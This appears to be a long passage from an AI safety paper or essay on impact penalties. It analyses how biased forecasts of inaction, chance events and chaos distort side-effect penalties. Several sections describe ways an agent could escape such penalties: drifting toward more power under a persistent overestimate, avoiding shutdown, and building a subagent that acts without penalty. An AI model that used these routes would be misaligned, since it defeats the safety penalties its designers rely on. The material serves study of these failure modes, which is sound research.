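The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. A learned utility that is off by 10 in one history out of a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.0001, but its largest error is 10. Ordinary training and testing can establish that the mean-squared error is small, but can hardly ever establish a limit on the largest error.

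For $T$ rounds, the bound becomes much weaker. The model error is divided by $1-\gamma$, and the whole expression is multiplied by

$$1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}.$$

A violation in a late round hardly affects the discounted total, so the error in that total can be small even when a late violation is likely. The margins must also exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible utility in one round. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist, at best, only for $\gamma$ below 1/3, and proposes limiting the size of the rewards otherwise.

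The ordering of the weights makes the condition stricter than that. The margin $\Delta_3$ can't exceed $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$ because three of the other weights are larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the multiplier is 111 after three rounds and more than a billion after ten, so the bound isn't useful for an agent that works for more than a few steps. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't imply that such an agent would fail.

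None of these bounds covers errors in forecasting what would happen if the agent did nothing. The model error $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ measures the distance from Nayebi's penalty, which assumes that the world stays the same if the agent does nothing. An agent could therefore have zero model error and still penalize itself for changes that would have happened anyway.

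## Why predictions of inaction are biased, and what each bias hides

Averaging more estimates reduces random error, which falls on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't reduce bias, which keeps falling on the same side. Forecasts of inaction are prone to bias because an agent learns about the world mostly by acting in it.

### Little data on doing nothing

Standing still rarely helps a trained agent with its task, so it seldom does so. Agents usually act at random early in training, but even random behavior contains few long pauses. An agent that picks evenly among four moves and a no-op will do nothing for nine steps in a row, the length of the rollouts in the 2019 gridworlds, about once in two million attempts. It can learn what one idle step does from the many single no-ops it sees, but it won't see the states that arise only after a long idle spell, such as the full sink in a kitchen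 where the robot has stopped washing up.

After training, the pauses that do occur are a poor sample of inaction in general. Suppose a self-driving agent stops steering only on straight stretches of road. All its data on not steering then comes from places where that is safe, and if its model generalizes from this data to a bend, the forecast will be too optimistic. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. A factory robot that stands still only when a motor has failed will associate idleness with breakdowns, much as an AI might associate staying off with bankrupt developers.

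Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe what such data can do to a world model. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the true probability that $s'$ follows. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the next state has the distribution

$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

If the agent nearly always takes the same action in $s$, a model can fit the data well by ignoring the action and predicting the average outcome. It then predicts the same outcome for a no-op as for the agent's usual action. Suppose an agent standing next to the conveyor belt lifts the vase off 99 times out of 100. Such a model will predict that the vase leaves the belt after a no-op too, so lifting it seems to change nothing and the penalty is close to zero.

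Nam and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained on expert behavior. They held each state fixed, swapped the recorded action for others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In all four simulated environments, the prediction changed less in states where the expert's goal left little choice of action. In one environment, the expert has to push a T-shaped block into position, so it moves towards the block whenever it is far away. In those states, swapping the action changed the prediction only slightly. A small change doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong, because some actions do make little difference.

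In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained six world models on expert demonstrations, had them predict the results of 1,750 action sequences, and ran the same sequences in a simulator to check the predictions. Some sequences repeated the expert's actions. The rest included altered expert actions, actions copied from a different starting situation, and movements drawn from the whole feasible range. All six models predicted the path of the robot's hands less accurately for the non-expert sequences, by 1 to 3.5 centimeters on a measure that combines position and rotation. Some of the predicted videos looked plausible but showed a different movement from the one commanded.

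A model can also miss a difference because the two futures look alike. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, give the example of a push that moves a hidden object out of reach but leaves the camera image unchanged. They scored how well five standard kinds of world model distinguished pairs of action sequences with different outcomes from pairs with the same outcome. On two tasks the scores lay between 0.58 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An agent with such a model could compare the push with doing nothing and find hardly any impact.

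This evidence is all indirect, because the tests involved unusual movements, not standing still. Thin data also does less harm where the world doesn't depend on the agent. A conveyor belt moves the same way whether the agent walks or stands, so the agent can learn about the belt while doing something else. In Nam and colleagues' formal version of this point, a model can cope with a new combination of state and action if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables and the training data covers those variables together.

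Their results fit the argument. When they gave models the true positions of objects instead of images, planning held up in new tasks where the robot only had to move through free space, but got worse in new tasks that involved handling objects, where the prediction error often rose ten- to a thousandfold. So the forecast of inaction is probably least accurate when the agent would have to stop halfway through handling something, such as a full tray it is carrying.

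### How people respond to an idle agent

People's behavior depends heavily on whether the agent acts. If a warehouse robot pauses for a second, nobody notices. If it stands still for a minute, a worker walks over to look. After ten minutes someone restarts it, and by the afternoon a manager has reassigned its work. A robot that has always worked will have data only on the one-second pause.

Suppose the robot's model predicts that if the robot did nothing, people would carry on as before and all the boxes in the warehouse would stay where they are. In reality, other workers would have moved most of them, so the penalty counts changes that would have happened without the robot.

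The same gap can make the penalty on power too small. Operators who find an idle robot may switch it off, but a robot that has never experienced a shutdown will predict that it keeps all its options while idle. It therefore overestimates the power it would have if it did nothing, so hiding from the operators seems to give it no extra power.

If an advanced AI were switched on and did nothing for a long time, its developers would try another design, much as the engineers in Armstrong and Levinstein's scenario would try again after a blocked signal. The inaction baseline then contains a second AI, whose behavior the first has to predict. If the second AI also measures its impact against its own inaction, its baseline contains a third, and this chain has no obvious end. The stepwise baseline avoids much of this problem because it replaces only one action with a no-op, though long inaction rollouts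 bring some of it back.

### When the data leaves the answer open

If an agent always acts in a given state, more data of the same kind won't show what would happen if it did nothing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* for their proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It would answer questions about the probability of one thing given another, which is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Armstrong and Levinstein added noise to the wire to avoid this. Bengio and colleagues point out that when the condition has probability zero, any prediction satisfies the training objective.

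The reason is easy to see from the average loss in a state $s$,

$$L(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ell(s,a),$$

where $\ell(s,a)$ measures how badly the model predicts what follows action $a$. If $\pi(\varnothing\mid s) = 0$, the term for the no-op vanishes however large $\ell(s,\varnothing)$ is. A model that predicts that the building will burn down if the agent stands still has the same loss as one that predicts a quiet afternoon.

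The agent still produces a number, which depends on its design. In Q-learning with a table of values, an untried action keeps the initial value the programmer set, often zero. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, an untried no-op then looks like a total loss of power. A neural network instead extrapolates from other states and actions, in a way that nobody chose.

Giving the no-op a tiny positive probability fixes the definition but barely helps a learner. Suppose the gas in Armstrong and Levinstein's wire blocks the signal one time in a million. Estimating the probability of a 50–50 event to within about ten percentage points takes about 25 observations, so a learner that only counted cases would need about 25 million starts to see enough blocked signals. An AI that starts once has to rely on its prior beliefs about gases and people.

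Bengio and colleagues want their system to answer some questions on the assumption that its output has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This is close to an inaction baseline, and is meant to stop the system from influencing the events it predicts. They accept that it works only if the assumption is consistent with the training data. Otherwise the conditional probability is again undefined, so any answer is allowed. They worry that a hidden goal could lead the system to choose a convenient answer, but the answer is arbitrary even without such a goal.

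### Which way the errors run

Robot world models overestimate success more often than not, but the exceptions are large. This suggests that a designer would be unwise to correct forecasts of inaction as if they always erred in the same direction.

The optimism comes partly from the training data. As *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes, robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly released model on 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator. The model predicts a value for each sequence, where higher means closer to success, and 79% of the failures got a value above 0.5. On average, successful sequences scored only 0.002 higher than failed ones.

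Their explanation applies equally to a no-op. A model that has seen only one action in each situation can predict that action's outcome perfectly without learning what any other action would do. More training on the original data made little difference. In an experiment with a physical robot arm, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on successful demonstrations alone. For 90% of the failing action sequences, its predicted final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure.

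Other tests found the same tendency:

- In *WorldGym* (2025), adding random noise to a robot's policy led the world model to overestimate its success significantly.
- *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its comparison models often overestimated success, because they generated plausible videos even for poor actions.
- In *DreamTrue* (2026), the predicted success rate of a comparison model followed the line $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true rate. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%.

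But *PrimeSim* (2026) found that a comparison model underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The model that Xu and colleagues tested was also far too pessimistic on a different set of tasks, giving 99.7% of the successful sequences a value of 0.5 or less. So the same released model can be biased in opposite directions on two sets of tasks.

The models in *WorldGym* and *PrimeSim* still ranked the policies more or less correctly, which is often enough to choose the best one. An impact penalty needs more than a correct ranking because it subtracts one value from another. A bias that affected both values equally would cancel out, but forecasts tend to get worse as actions become less familiar. An agent that rarely idles will therefore tend to misjudge the no-op more than its usual action.

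### Four cases for a penalty on power

Suppose an action gives the agent an attainable utility of 12, and idling would actually give it 10. The correct AUP penalty, before scaling, is 2. If the agent forecasts 12 for idling, the penalty falls to 0. If it forecasts 8, the penalty doubles to 4. For an action that lowers attainable utility to 8, the effects are reversed, so a forecast of 12 doubles the penalty and a forecast of 8 removes it. The table below also includes a penalty that counts only losses.

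| Action | Forecast for idling (truth: 10) | AUP penalty (correct: 2) | Losses-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains power (12) | Too high (12) | 0 | 0 (correct: 0) |
| Gains power (12) | Too low (8) | 4 | 0 (correct: 0) |
| Loses power (8) | Too high (12) | 4 | 4 (correct: 2) |
| Loses power (8) | Too low (8) | 0 | 0 (correct: 2) |

If only the forecast for idling is wrong, and it is off by $e$, the earlier formula for the penalty reduces to $|\Delta - e|$. The penalty is too small whenever the error has the same sign as the true change and is less than twice its size. If the error is exactly twice the true change, the penalty is correct by accident. For example, suppose idling would give the agent 10, but it forecasts 14. The action that gives it 12 then gets the correct penalty of 2, but the agent has mistaken a gain for a loss. A losses-only penalty would also be 2, although the agent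 has lost nothing.

If an agent persistently overestimates its idle power, it can raise its actual power to the forecast level without a penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, it can do so again at every step. Suppose power stays constant while the agent idles, and the agent always overestimates its idle power by 2. Starting at 10, it can move to 12 without a penalty, then forecast 14 for idling and move to 14, reaching 30 after ten steps. With correct forecasts, the same increases would have incurred a penalty of 2 per step, or 20 in total. The inaction baseline limits this drift because it always uses the same idle world for comparison, so an overestimate of 2 permits a total unpenalized gain of only 2.

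A persistent underestimate has the reverse effect. The agent can lose 2 points of power at every step without penalty, but a gain of 2 incurs a penalty of 4. A designer who mainly fears that the agent will accumulate control would prefer this error, while one worried about broken vases would prefer the overestimate, since breaking things usually lowers attainable utility.

Both errors can arise without the agent manipulating its forecast. The robot overestimates the power it would have if idle because it has never experienced a shutdown, while the Q-learner underestimates it because it has never tried the no-op, whose value is still at its initial zero.

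### Disasters that excuse damage

An agent can escape a penalty for damage even when its forecast is accurate. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, a no-op leads to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent can spill it without a penalty.

The result is even odder if the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Suppose one goal is worth 1 if the coffee stays in the cup, and another is worth 1 if the car stays on the road. After a no-op, both are worth 0. Careful driving keeps both at 1, for an AUP penalty of 2. Rough driving that spills the coffee keeps only the second at 1, for a penalty of 1. The agent is penalized for every moment it doesn't crash, and penalized less if it spills the coffee. A losses-only penalty is 0 in both cases. A better forecast would not help, because the problem is treating a no-op as harmless.

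The formula uses only the forecast, so a false prediction of disaster removes the penalty just as a correct one does. Suppose the road is straight and the car would roll safely to a stop if the agent stopped driving. If the agent has never done this there and its model predicts a crash, it still incurs no penalty for getting the coffee.

A mistaken belief that damage would happen anyway can shrink the penalty even when the agent isn't certain of it. For example, a goal might be worth 1 while a vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. An agent that is 90% sure the vase will break anyway forecasts a value of 0.1 for doing nothing, so its losses-only penalty for breaking the vase is 0.1. If the vase would in fact have survived, the correct penalty is 1. If walking around the vase reduces task reward by 0.2, the mistaken agent will walk straight through and break it, while an agent with the correct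 forecast will walk around it.

The forecasting error cancels only if the agent leaves the vase intact. If the agent walks past the vase, the same pessimistic forecast applies to both branches, so the penalty is correctly zero. If it breaks the vase, that branch has nothing left to forecast, so the full error remains in the inaction branch and makes the penalty for this harmful action wrong.

More generally, suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to the destruction happening anyway, and the true probability is $p_0$. The penalty is then

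$$\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

times the correct one. Small errors matter most near certainty. If a vase really had a 90% chance of breaking, a forecast of 99% cuts the penalty for breaking it from 0.1 to 0.01. If its true chance was 1%, a forecast of 10% only cuts the penalty from 0.99 to 0.90. None of this requires the agent to set up the disaster itself, which is a separate danger.

The opposite mistake is to predict that nothing will change when something will. In the sushi environment, suppose the agent was always walking when the human ate. It has learned that the dish disappears while it walks, but its model predicts that the dish would stay on the belt if it stood still. The agent is then penalized when the human eats, and can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The false prediction makes the inaction baseline the same as the starting state, so the agent again has an incentive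 to interfere.

A wrong forecast can even improve the agent's incentives when the baseline is bad. Vika describes a car on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the agent has accelerated, a no-op keeps the car moving at the same speed, through the light and into the pedestrian. As with the shopper's open door, the agent is penalized for the predicted harm when it accelerates. The stepwise baseline then includes that harm, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while braking probably would. An agent that wrongly expected the car to coast to a halt would have a reason to brake. An agent with the inaction baseline and a correct forecast would also have one, because in that baseline the car never set off.

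### What inaction means for a driver

The driving example has also led to a dispute about what an agent should forecast. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, then every other driver on a busy road is having an enormous impact on you by continuing to drive, because you would be stuck behind a pile-up if they all let go. Hardly anyone thinks of ordinary driving this way.

Defenders of inaction baselines answer that the comparison should be with drivers who never left their garages. In that baseline there is no pile-up, but the roads are empty, so other drivers now have an impact on you because they keep you from driving at 120 miles per hour. The baseline also needs a moment when the inaction begins, which is clear in a reinforcement learning episode but not obvious in a person's life.

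Critics prefer to compare a driver's behavior with what people expected the driver to do. Ordinary driving then has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one, which matches common sense. The reply is that this baseline is also a counterfactual, since somebody has to work out what would have happened if everything had gone as expected. It also depends on information from people, who may find their expectations hard to state or may not have a single clear expectation. Someone surprised by a friend's behavior often also thinks they should have seen it coming. The critics accept much of this, and offer the expected course of events mainly as an account of what people find impactful. They do not claim that it would work in a penalty.

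The same reply applies to other substitutes, including the suggestion that a self-driving car should follow the road by default. In a comment under Vika's essay, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behavior and using it as the baseline at each step. The agent could practice this policy and collect plenty of data on it, which would help make up for the lack of data on no-ops. But whenever the agent did something else, it would still have to predict what the dumber policy would have led to.

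Only a recorded state avoids the need to forecast the baseline, and recorded states have their own problems. Using the starting state as the baseline encourages the agent to interfere. A reader of the same essay proposed the current state, which Turner finds attractive but rejects because it would heavily penalize the agent for letting its operators switch it off. An agent that is running now and could avoid shutdown would lose most of its attainable utility by allowing it.

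## Chance and chaos in the counterfactual

Even with a perfect model, an agent's estimate of what would have happened if it had done nothing depends on how it handles chance events. It can simulate the alternative with fresh chance events, average over all the chance events that might have occurred, or keep the ones that did occur, which gives a same-luck counterfactual.

### One coin, three penalties

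Suppose a caretaker tosses a fair coin every evening and locks the storeroom if it lands heads. A robot has one auxiliary goal, with an attainable utility of 1 if the storeroom is open and 0 if it is locked. The robot can cross the hall, which has no effect on the coin, turn the coin over after it lands but before the caretaker looks, or lock the storeroom itself, whatever the coin shows.

If the robot simulates one future with its action and another with a no-op, each simulation has its own coin toss. The two tosses disagree half the time, so crossing the hall has an average penalty of 0.5. The robot's model of the coin is perfect, so estimation noise doesn't cause this penalty. If the robot compares probabilities instead, the storeroom has a 50% chance of being open in both cases and the penalty is 0. If both simulations use the same toss, the door is in the same state in each and the penalty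 is again 0.

| Action | Independent samples | Probabilities | Same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the hall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn the coin over | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lock the storeroom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 after tails, 0 after heads |

If the robot samples the futures independently, it is penalized for the coin toss whatever it does. Taking more samples helps only if the robot averages the futures before subtracting them, which amounts to comparing probabilities. If it averages the penalties instead, the average converges to 0.5.

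Turning the coin over makes the other two methods give different results. The storeroom is still open on half of all evenings, so the probabilities show no impact, but the outcome of every evening is the opposite of what it would have been.

AUP compares averages, which is cruder than comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. Suppose a gamble turns an attainable utility of 0.5 into either 1 or 0, with equal chances. The average stays at 0.5, so the AUP penalty is zero, although the gamble is certain to change the agent's power. If a planner runs a random simulator once per branch, the two samples are independent unless both runs use the same random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in a simulation.

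### Where the proof against interference stops

The choice of comparison also affects whether the agent has a reason to interfere. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an agent an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. They prove that, in deterministic worlds, a baseline removes the agent's incentive to interfere.

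Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. In a world that moves irreversibly from state $x_0$ to state $x_1$ unless the agent stops it, the agent can reach both states from $x_0$ but only $x_1$ from $x_1$. It gains by holding the world in $x_0$ whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(i)$ is the probability that the future task is to reach $x_i$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it interferes unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to be reaching $x_1$ as reaching $x_0$.

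The remedy is a simulated reference agent that starts each future task from the inaction baseline. The real agent earns the reward for a task only once both have reached the goal. If it needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the reward is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. An interference incentive exists if, with the current task's reward set to zero, some policy collects more auxiliary reward than doing nothing does. The proof that none exists is short:

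1. Whatever the agent does, $\max(n,n')$ is at least $n'$, so the reward for a task is at most $\gamma^{n'}$.
2. An agent that does nothing is in the baseline state itself, so $n = n'$ and it earns exactly $\gamma^{n'}$.
3. The same holds for every task and time step, so no policy earns more than doing nothing.

In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so the result covers that penalty too.

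The second step fails when outcomes depend on chance, because two runs of doing nothing can end in different states. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a human who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Their published algorithm samples the baseline run separately from the real one. For a task that needs the vase, ignoring delays, an agent that leaves the human alone earns the reward only if the vase survives in both runs, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Guarding the vase raises this to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere. If both runs use the same random outcomes, the probability is 0.9 either way and guarding gains nothing.

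Averaging only the baseline doesn't help, because an idle agent would be penalized for accidents it didn't cause. On days when the human breaks the vase, the agent would compare a value of 0 with an average of 0.9.

Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the human alone in the unlucky 10% of cases and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. They therefore suggest fixing the random seed, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

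Their experiments used gridworlds without chance events. In the sushi world, the agent with no baseline interfered once per episode and the agent with a baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the values, the baseline cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The network version was less reliable at avoiding side effects, causing 0.22 per episode in the box world and 1.04 in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with 1 and 3 for an agent without the auxiliary reward.

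The agent in these experiments learned its own baseline by sampling from its experience of no-ops. In any state where it had not yet tried a no-op, it assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model of the no-op, which is encouraging, but the test was easy. Only the sushi world changes by itself, and because none of these worlds has chance events, a single no-op in each state is enough to learn what follows.

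### Intervention and counterfactual

Causal inference distinguishes between averaging over luck and holding it fixed. In a structural causal model, each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, which contains all the luck. To predict the effect of an intervention, we impose an action and average over the noise. To compute a counterfactual, we infer the noise from what actually happened, then recalculate the outcome for a different action with that noise held fixed.

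*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why the difference matters by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 80% of patients recover, so the average effects are identical. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it.

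Their measure of harm compares action $a$ and its outcome $y$ with a default action $\bar a$. Leaving out background variables, it is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,y^*) - U(a,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome the default action might have had for the same patient, and $U$ is the patient's utility. If survival is worth 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit, defined the same way for gains, is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so their average effects do not distinguish them.

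This is in effect an impact penalty that counts only losses, measured against a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way. It also needs a default action, and Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo or standard clinical practice where "no action" would be the wrong comparison.

A trial can't measure the harm directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. If we know only that 50% of untreated and 80% of treated patients recover, the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone who dies after treatment would also have died without it, and 0.2 if all of them would have lived. Only knowledge of how the treatment works can narrow the range.

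### Reusing the luck that occurred

An agent has the same problem as the trial. The storeroom would be open half the time whether the robot left the coin alone or turned it over, so the agent couldn't tell from records of those evenings whether turning the coin over had reversed the result or had no effect. More data wouldn't help, since the proof in *Counterfactual World Models* holds even for a perfect predictor of outcomes.

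The paper's way around this limit is an assumption about physics. Consider a boat pushed by a hidden current. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, the current moves the boat by nearly the same amount whatever the engine does, at least over a short time. The position that the boat would have reached under another action $a'$ is then approximately

$$y + \big[m(a') - m(a)\big],$$

where $y$ is the observed position, and $m(a)$ and $m(a')$ are the average positions that an ordinary world model predicts for the action taken and for the alternative. Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 meters north with the engine on and stay put with it off. With the engine on, the boat ends up 10 meters north and 3 meters east. The formula puts the idle boat 3 meters east of its starting point.

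Comparing the observed position with the model's average prediction for an idle boat would count the 3 meters of drift as the agent's impact. The corrected baseline leaves only the 10 meters due to the engine. For a penalty on distance alone, the difference between the two average predictions would give the same answer without the observation. But other penalties depend on where an idle boat would actually have ended up. If there is a rock 3 meters to the east, for example, an idle boat would have hit it.

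In four simulated environments, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, ordinary world models left 54–62% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes unexplained. With the correction, the same models left only 4–14% unexplained. An ideal predictor that knew the whole simulator but not the observed outcome left about 50% unexplained, so using the observed outcome helped more than having a perfect model. Models of a simulated underwater vehicle needed sixteen times as much training data to get down to 6–10%. The correction also helped with choosing actions in hindsight. It found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome.

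Several of the method's assumptions are awkward for an impact penalty:

- The training data must cover the alternative action. An agent that rarely idles has little data for the term $m(\varnothing)$.
- The hidden disturbance must add its own push. A worn motor instead scales the agent's command, and with this kind of fault the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones.
- Nothing may collide during the step. In a task where a robot pushes a block, the correction explained at most 6% of the variation in the block's velocity, even with exact average predictions, while ignoring the observed outcome explained 20–39%.
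- The method covers a single step, and it does not chain corrections over long horizons.

The collision problem is the most serious, because breaking a vase usually involves a collision. The single-step limit suits the basic stepwise baseline, but inaction rollouts also depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. Ordinary data can reveal some cases where the method will fail, but can't confirm that it will work.

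Kim and colleagues measured how much it helps an agent learn when the alternative futures it compares share the same random events. They trained agents on the dinosaur game, using a perfect simulator to generate the futures. Agents trained on futures with independent random events hit 7.3% of obstacles on average, while those trained on futures with shared random events hit 3.3%. Both groups had exact futures, so prediction accuracy can't explain the gap. A few bad runs may account for much of it, though, since results in the independent group had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

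Their algorithm can work with less accurate counterfactuals than a penalty can. Its learning signal is correct on average under any causal model that gives the right outcome probabilities, even if the model matches individual outcomes wrongly. But a penalty for turning the coin over is 0 or 1 depending on how the model matches those outcomes.

### When small differences grow

Holding luck fixed works less well over long periods, because many processes are chaotic and small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. A same-luck comparison would count the whole result as an effect of the breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since many other trivial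 events could have swung such a close election. They therefore count only changes that someone could have predicted in advance.

The penalty depends on how well the agent predicts. Suppose an agent puts Alice's probability of winning the vote at $0.5 + k/2$ after apricots and $0.5 - k/2$ after biscuits, where $k$ is 0 if the agent cannot predict the vote at all and 1 if it predicts the vote perfectly. The probabilities differ by $k$, so the penalty for the same breakfast rises from 0 to 1 as the agent's skill improves. Comparing probabilities therefore penalizes a perfect predictor no less than comparing two exact futures would.

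Armstrong and Levinstein think an AI's limited foresight helps to separate accidental effects from the large deliberate ones they want to prevent. An AI that can't predict the election assigns nearly the same probabilities to its outcomes either way. But an AI that plans to seize control has to predict that the plan will work, so its forecast includes that effect.

Lindner and colleagues consider a chaotic world, in which almost any action leads to a state fundamentally different from the baseline. Such actions carry a large penalty, so the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, it may also cause real damage. The better the agent predicts details, for instance with a powerful physics engine, the stronger its reason to do nothing. How much this matters depends on whether ordinary work requires the actions that set off the chaos, since most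 work requires walking but little of it requires firing a weapon.

They reject the idea of limiting the agent's foresight, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects. The objection also weakens Armstrong and Levinstein's point, because ignorance can remove the penalty for careless damage as well as for the effects of eating breakfast. If an agent pours solvent down a drain with no idea whether the fish downstream will live, and gives them a 50% chance with or without the solvent, its penalty is zero.

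Describing the world in broad terms only partly helps. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop doesn't need to model each customer, and leaving out that detail removes many irrelevant differences. But Lindner and colleagues point out that chaos also affects coarse features such as the weather, and that an advanced AI might do better with finer features of its own. They think the deviation measure has to solve the problem by treating a changed forecast for Tuesday differently from a hurricane.

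AUP offers one way to do that, since it compares what the agent could achieve instead of comparing states. Air molecules will be arranged differently in any two branches of a chaotic world, but the agent can keep a vase whole in both. If an auxiliary goal rewards having a vase, breaking it lowers the attainable utility in every branch, while a shift in the wind does not. This works only if the auxiliary goals aren't mostly about trivial details. Critics suspect that randomly chosen goals would mainly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Defenders reply that goals can be functions of what the agent observes, and that a large gain or loss of power changes how well the agent could achieve almost any goal.

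Another option is to exempt effects that are hard to predict, which is roughly how people assign responsibility. They blame a pedestrian for stepping into traffic, but not for walking under a brick that happens to fall. An agent could try to exploit this exemption by causing unpredictable effects on purpose. If it serves apricots in order to elect Alice, however, it must expect them to help her, and the comparison of probabilities counts that expectation. This safeguard fails if the agent plans with a better model than the one that computes its penalty, and it gives no protection when the agent doesn't care what its disturbances lead to.

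### The unlucky agent

A penalty based on expected effects can also fail to accumulate over repeated attempts. In the original 2018 definition of AUP, the agent grades each plan by its expected utility minus the penalties for its actions. Suppose pressing a button has an expected utility of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. The agent will never make a plan with more than five presses. But if it presses once and nothing happens, it makes a new plan, whose grade doesn't include the penalty for the earlier press. If the presses keep failing, the agent can go on indefinitely, at least until it revises its model of the button. After twenty failures it has caused 2 points of impact, but it still grades its next plan as highly as its first.

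Turner's fix is to carry past penalties forward. It subtracts the accumulated total from every plan that includes an action other than the no-op, but not from a plan to do nothing from now on. After four failed presses, a fifth is worth $0.5 - 0.1 - 0.4 = 0$, the same as doing nothing, and if that fails too, a sixth is worth less than doing nothing. The total resets to zero at the start of each planning period, which the definition suggests could last a century. The carried-over penalties still come from the agent's own model, so an agent that underestimated its impact when it pressed the button carries forward too small a total.

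## Counterfactuals that favour the agent

A comparison with inaction can favor the agent either because the agent has arranged the baseline or because it has forecast the baseline wrongly. Suppose a vase is in a robot's way. The robot can set the vase at the end of a moving conveyor belt, predict correctly that it will now fall if the robot does nothing, and knock it over without a penalty. A better predictor would not change this, because the forecast is already accurate. The robot would also escape the penalty for knocking the vase off its shelf if it wrongly predicted that the vase was about to fall anyway, but a better predictor would remove that error.

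### Building a second agent

Stuart Armstrong gives the best-known argument about arranged baselines in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The stepwise baseline never penalizes a no-op, so an agent can build a subagent, a second machine that pursues the same task, and take no-ops from then on. The subagent's work never adds to the penalty, so the agent only has to avoid a penalty while building it.

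Armstrong's gridworld has a blue button and a red one. The agent earns its task reward when any robot first steps on the blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on the red button. If the agent is $n$ steps from the red button, its attainable utility for that goal is $\gamma^n$. Parts for a subagent lie within reach, and the agent proceeds like this:

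1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The agent is still $n$ steps from the red button, so the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. Attainable utility describes what would happen if the agent now headed for the red button, and a subagent that stands still for two turns neither helps nor hinders that. The value is still $\gamma^n$.
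4. It takes no-ops forever. After two turns the subagent has no restrictions.

With many auxiliary goals, the program has to be cleverer. If the agent started pursuing one of them, the subagent would have to help or obstruct it just enough to keep the attainable utility unchanged, perhaps by dismantling itself. The subagent never has to do this, because the agent never pursues those goals.

*Appendix*, an earlier essay in the same series, shows how much power can go unpenalised. The agent must travel down a long corridor lined with teleporters, and it can reach the red button only by teleporter. Approaching a teleporter raises the agent's attainable utility and moving away lowers it, so an agent with a heavy penalty zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest one. If it can build a subagent, it builds one and stands still instead. The subagent walks into a teleporter and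 jumps straight to the blue button.

In all these cases, the agent correctly predicts the result of doing nothing and does not need to deceive anyone. It only has to find the plan with the best total of reward and penalty. However, Armstrong worked out the plans by hand rather than training an agent to find them.

### What rollouts catch

Inaction rollouts fix part of the problem. The agent does nothing in both the rollout and reality, so the subagent cannot tell them apart and acts the same way in each. Any effect the subagent has on the auxiliary goals then counts toward the penalty for building it. As Armstrong notes, the rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

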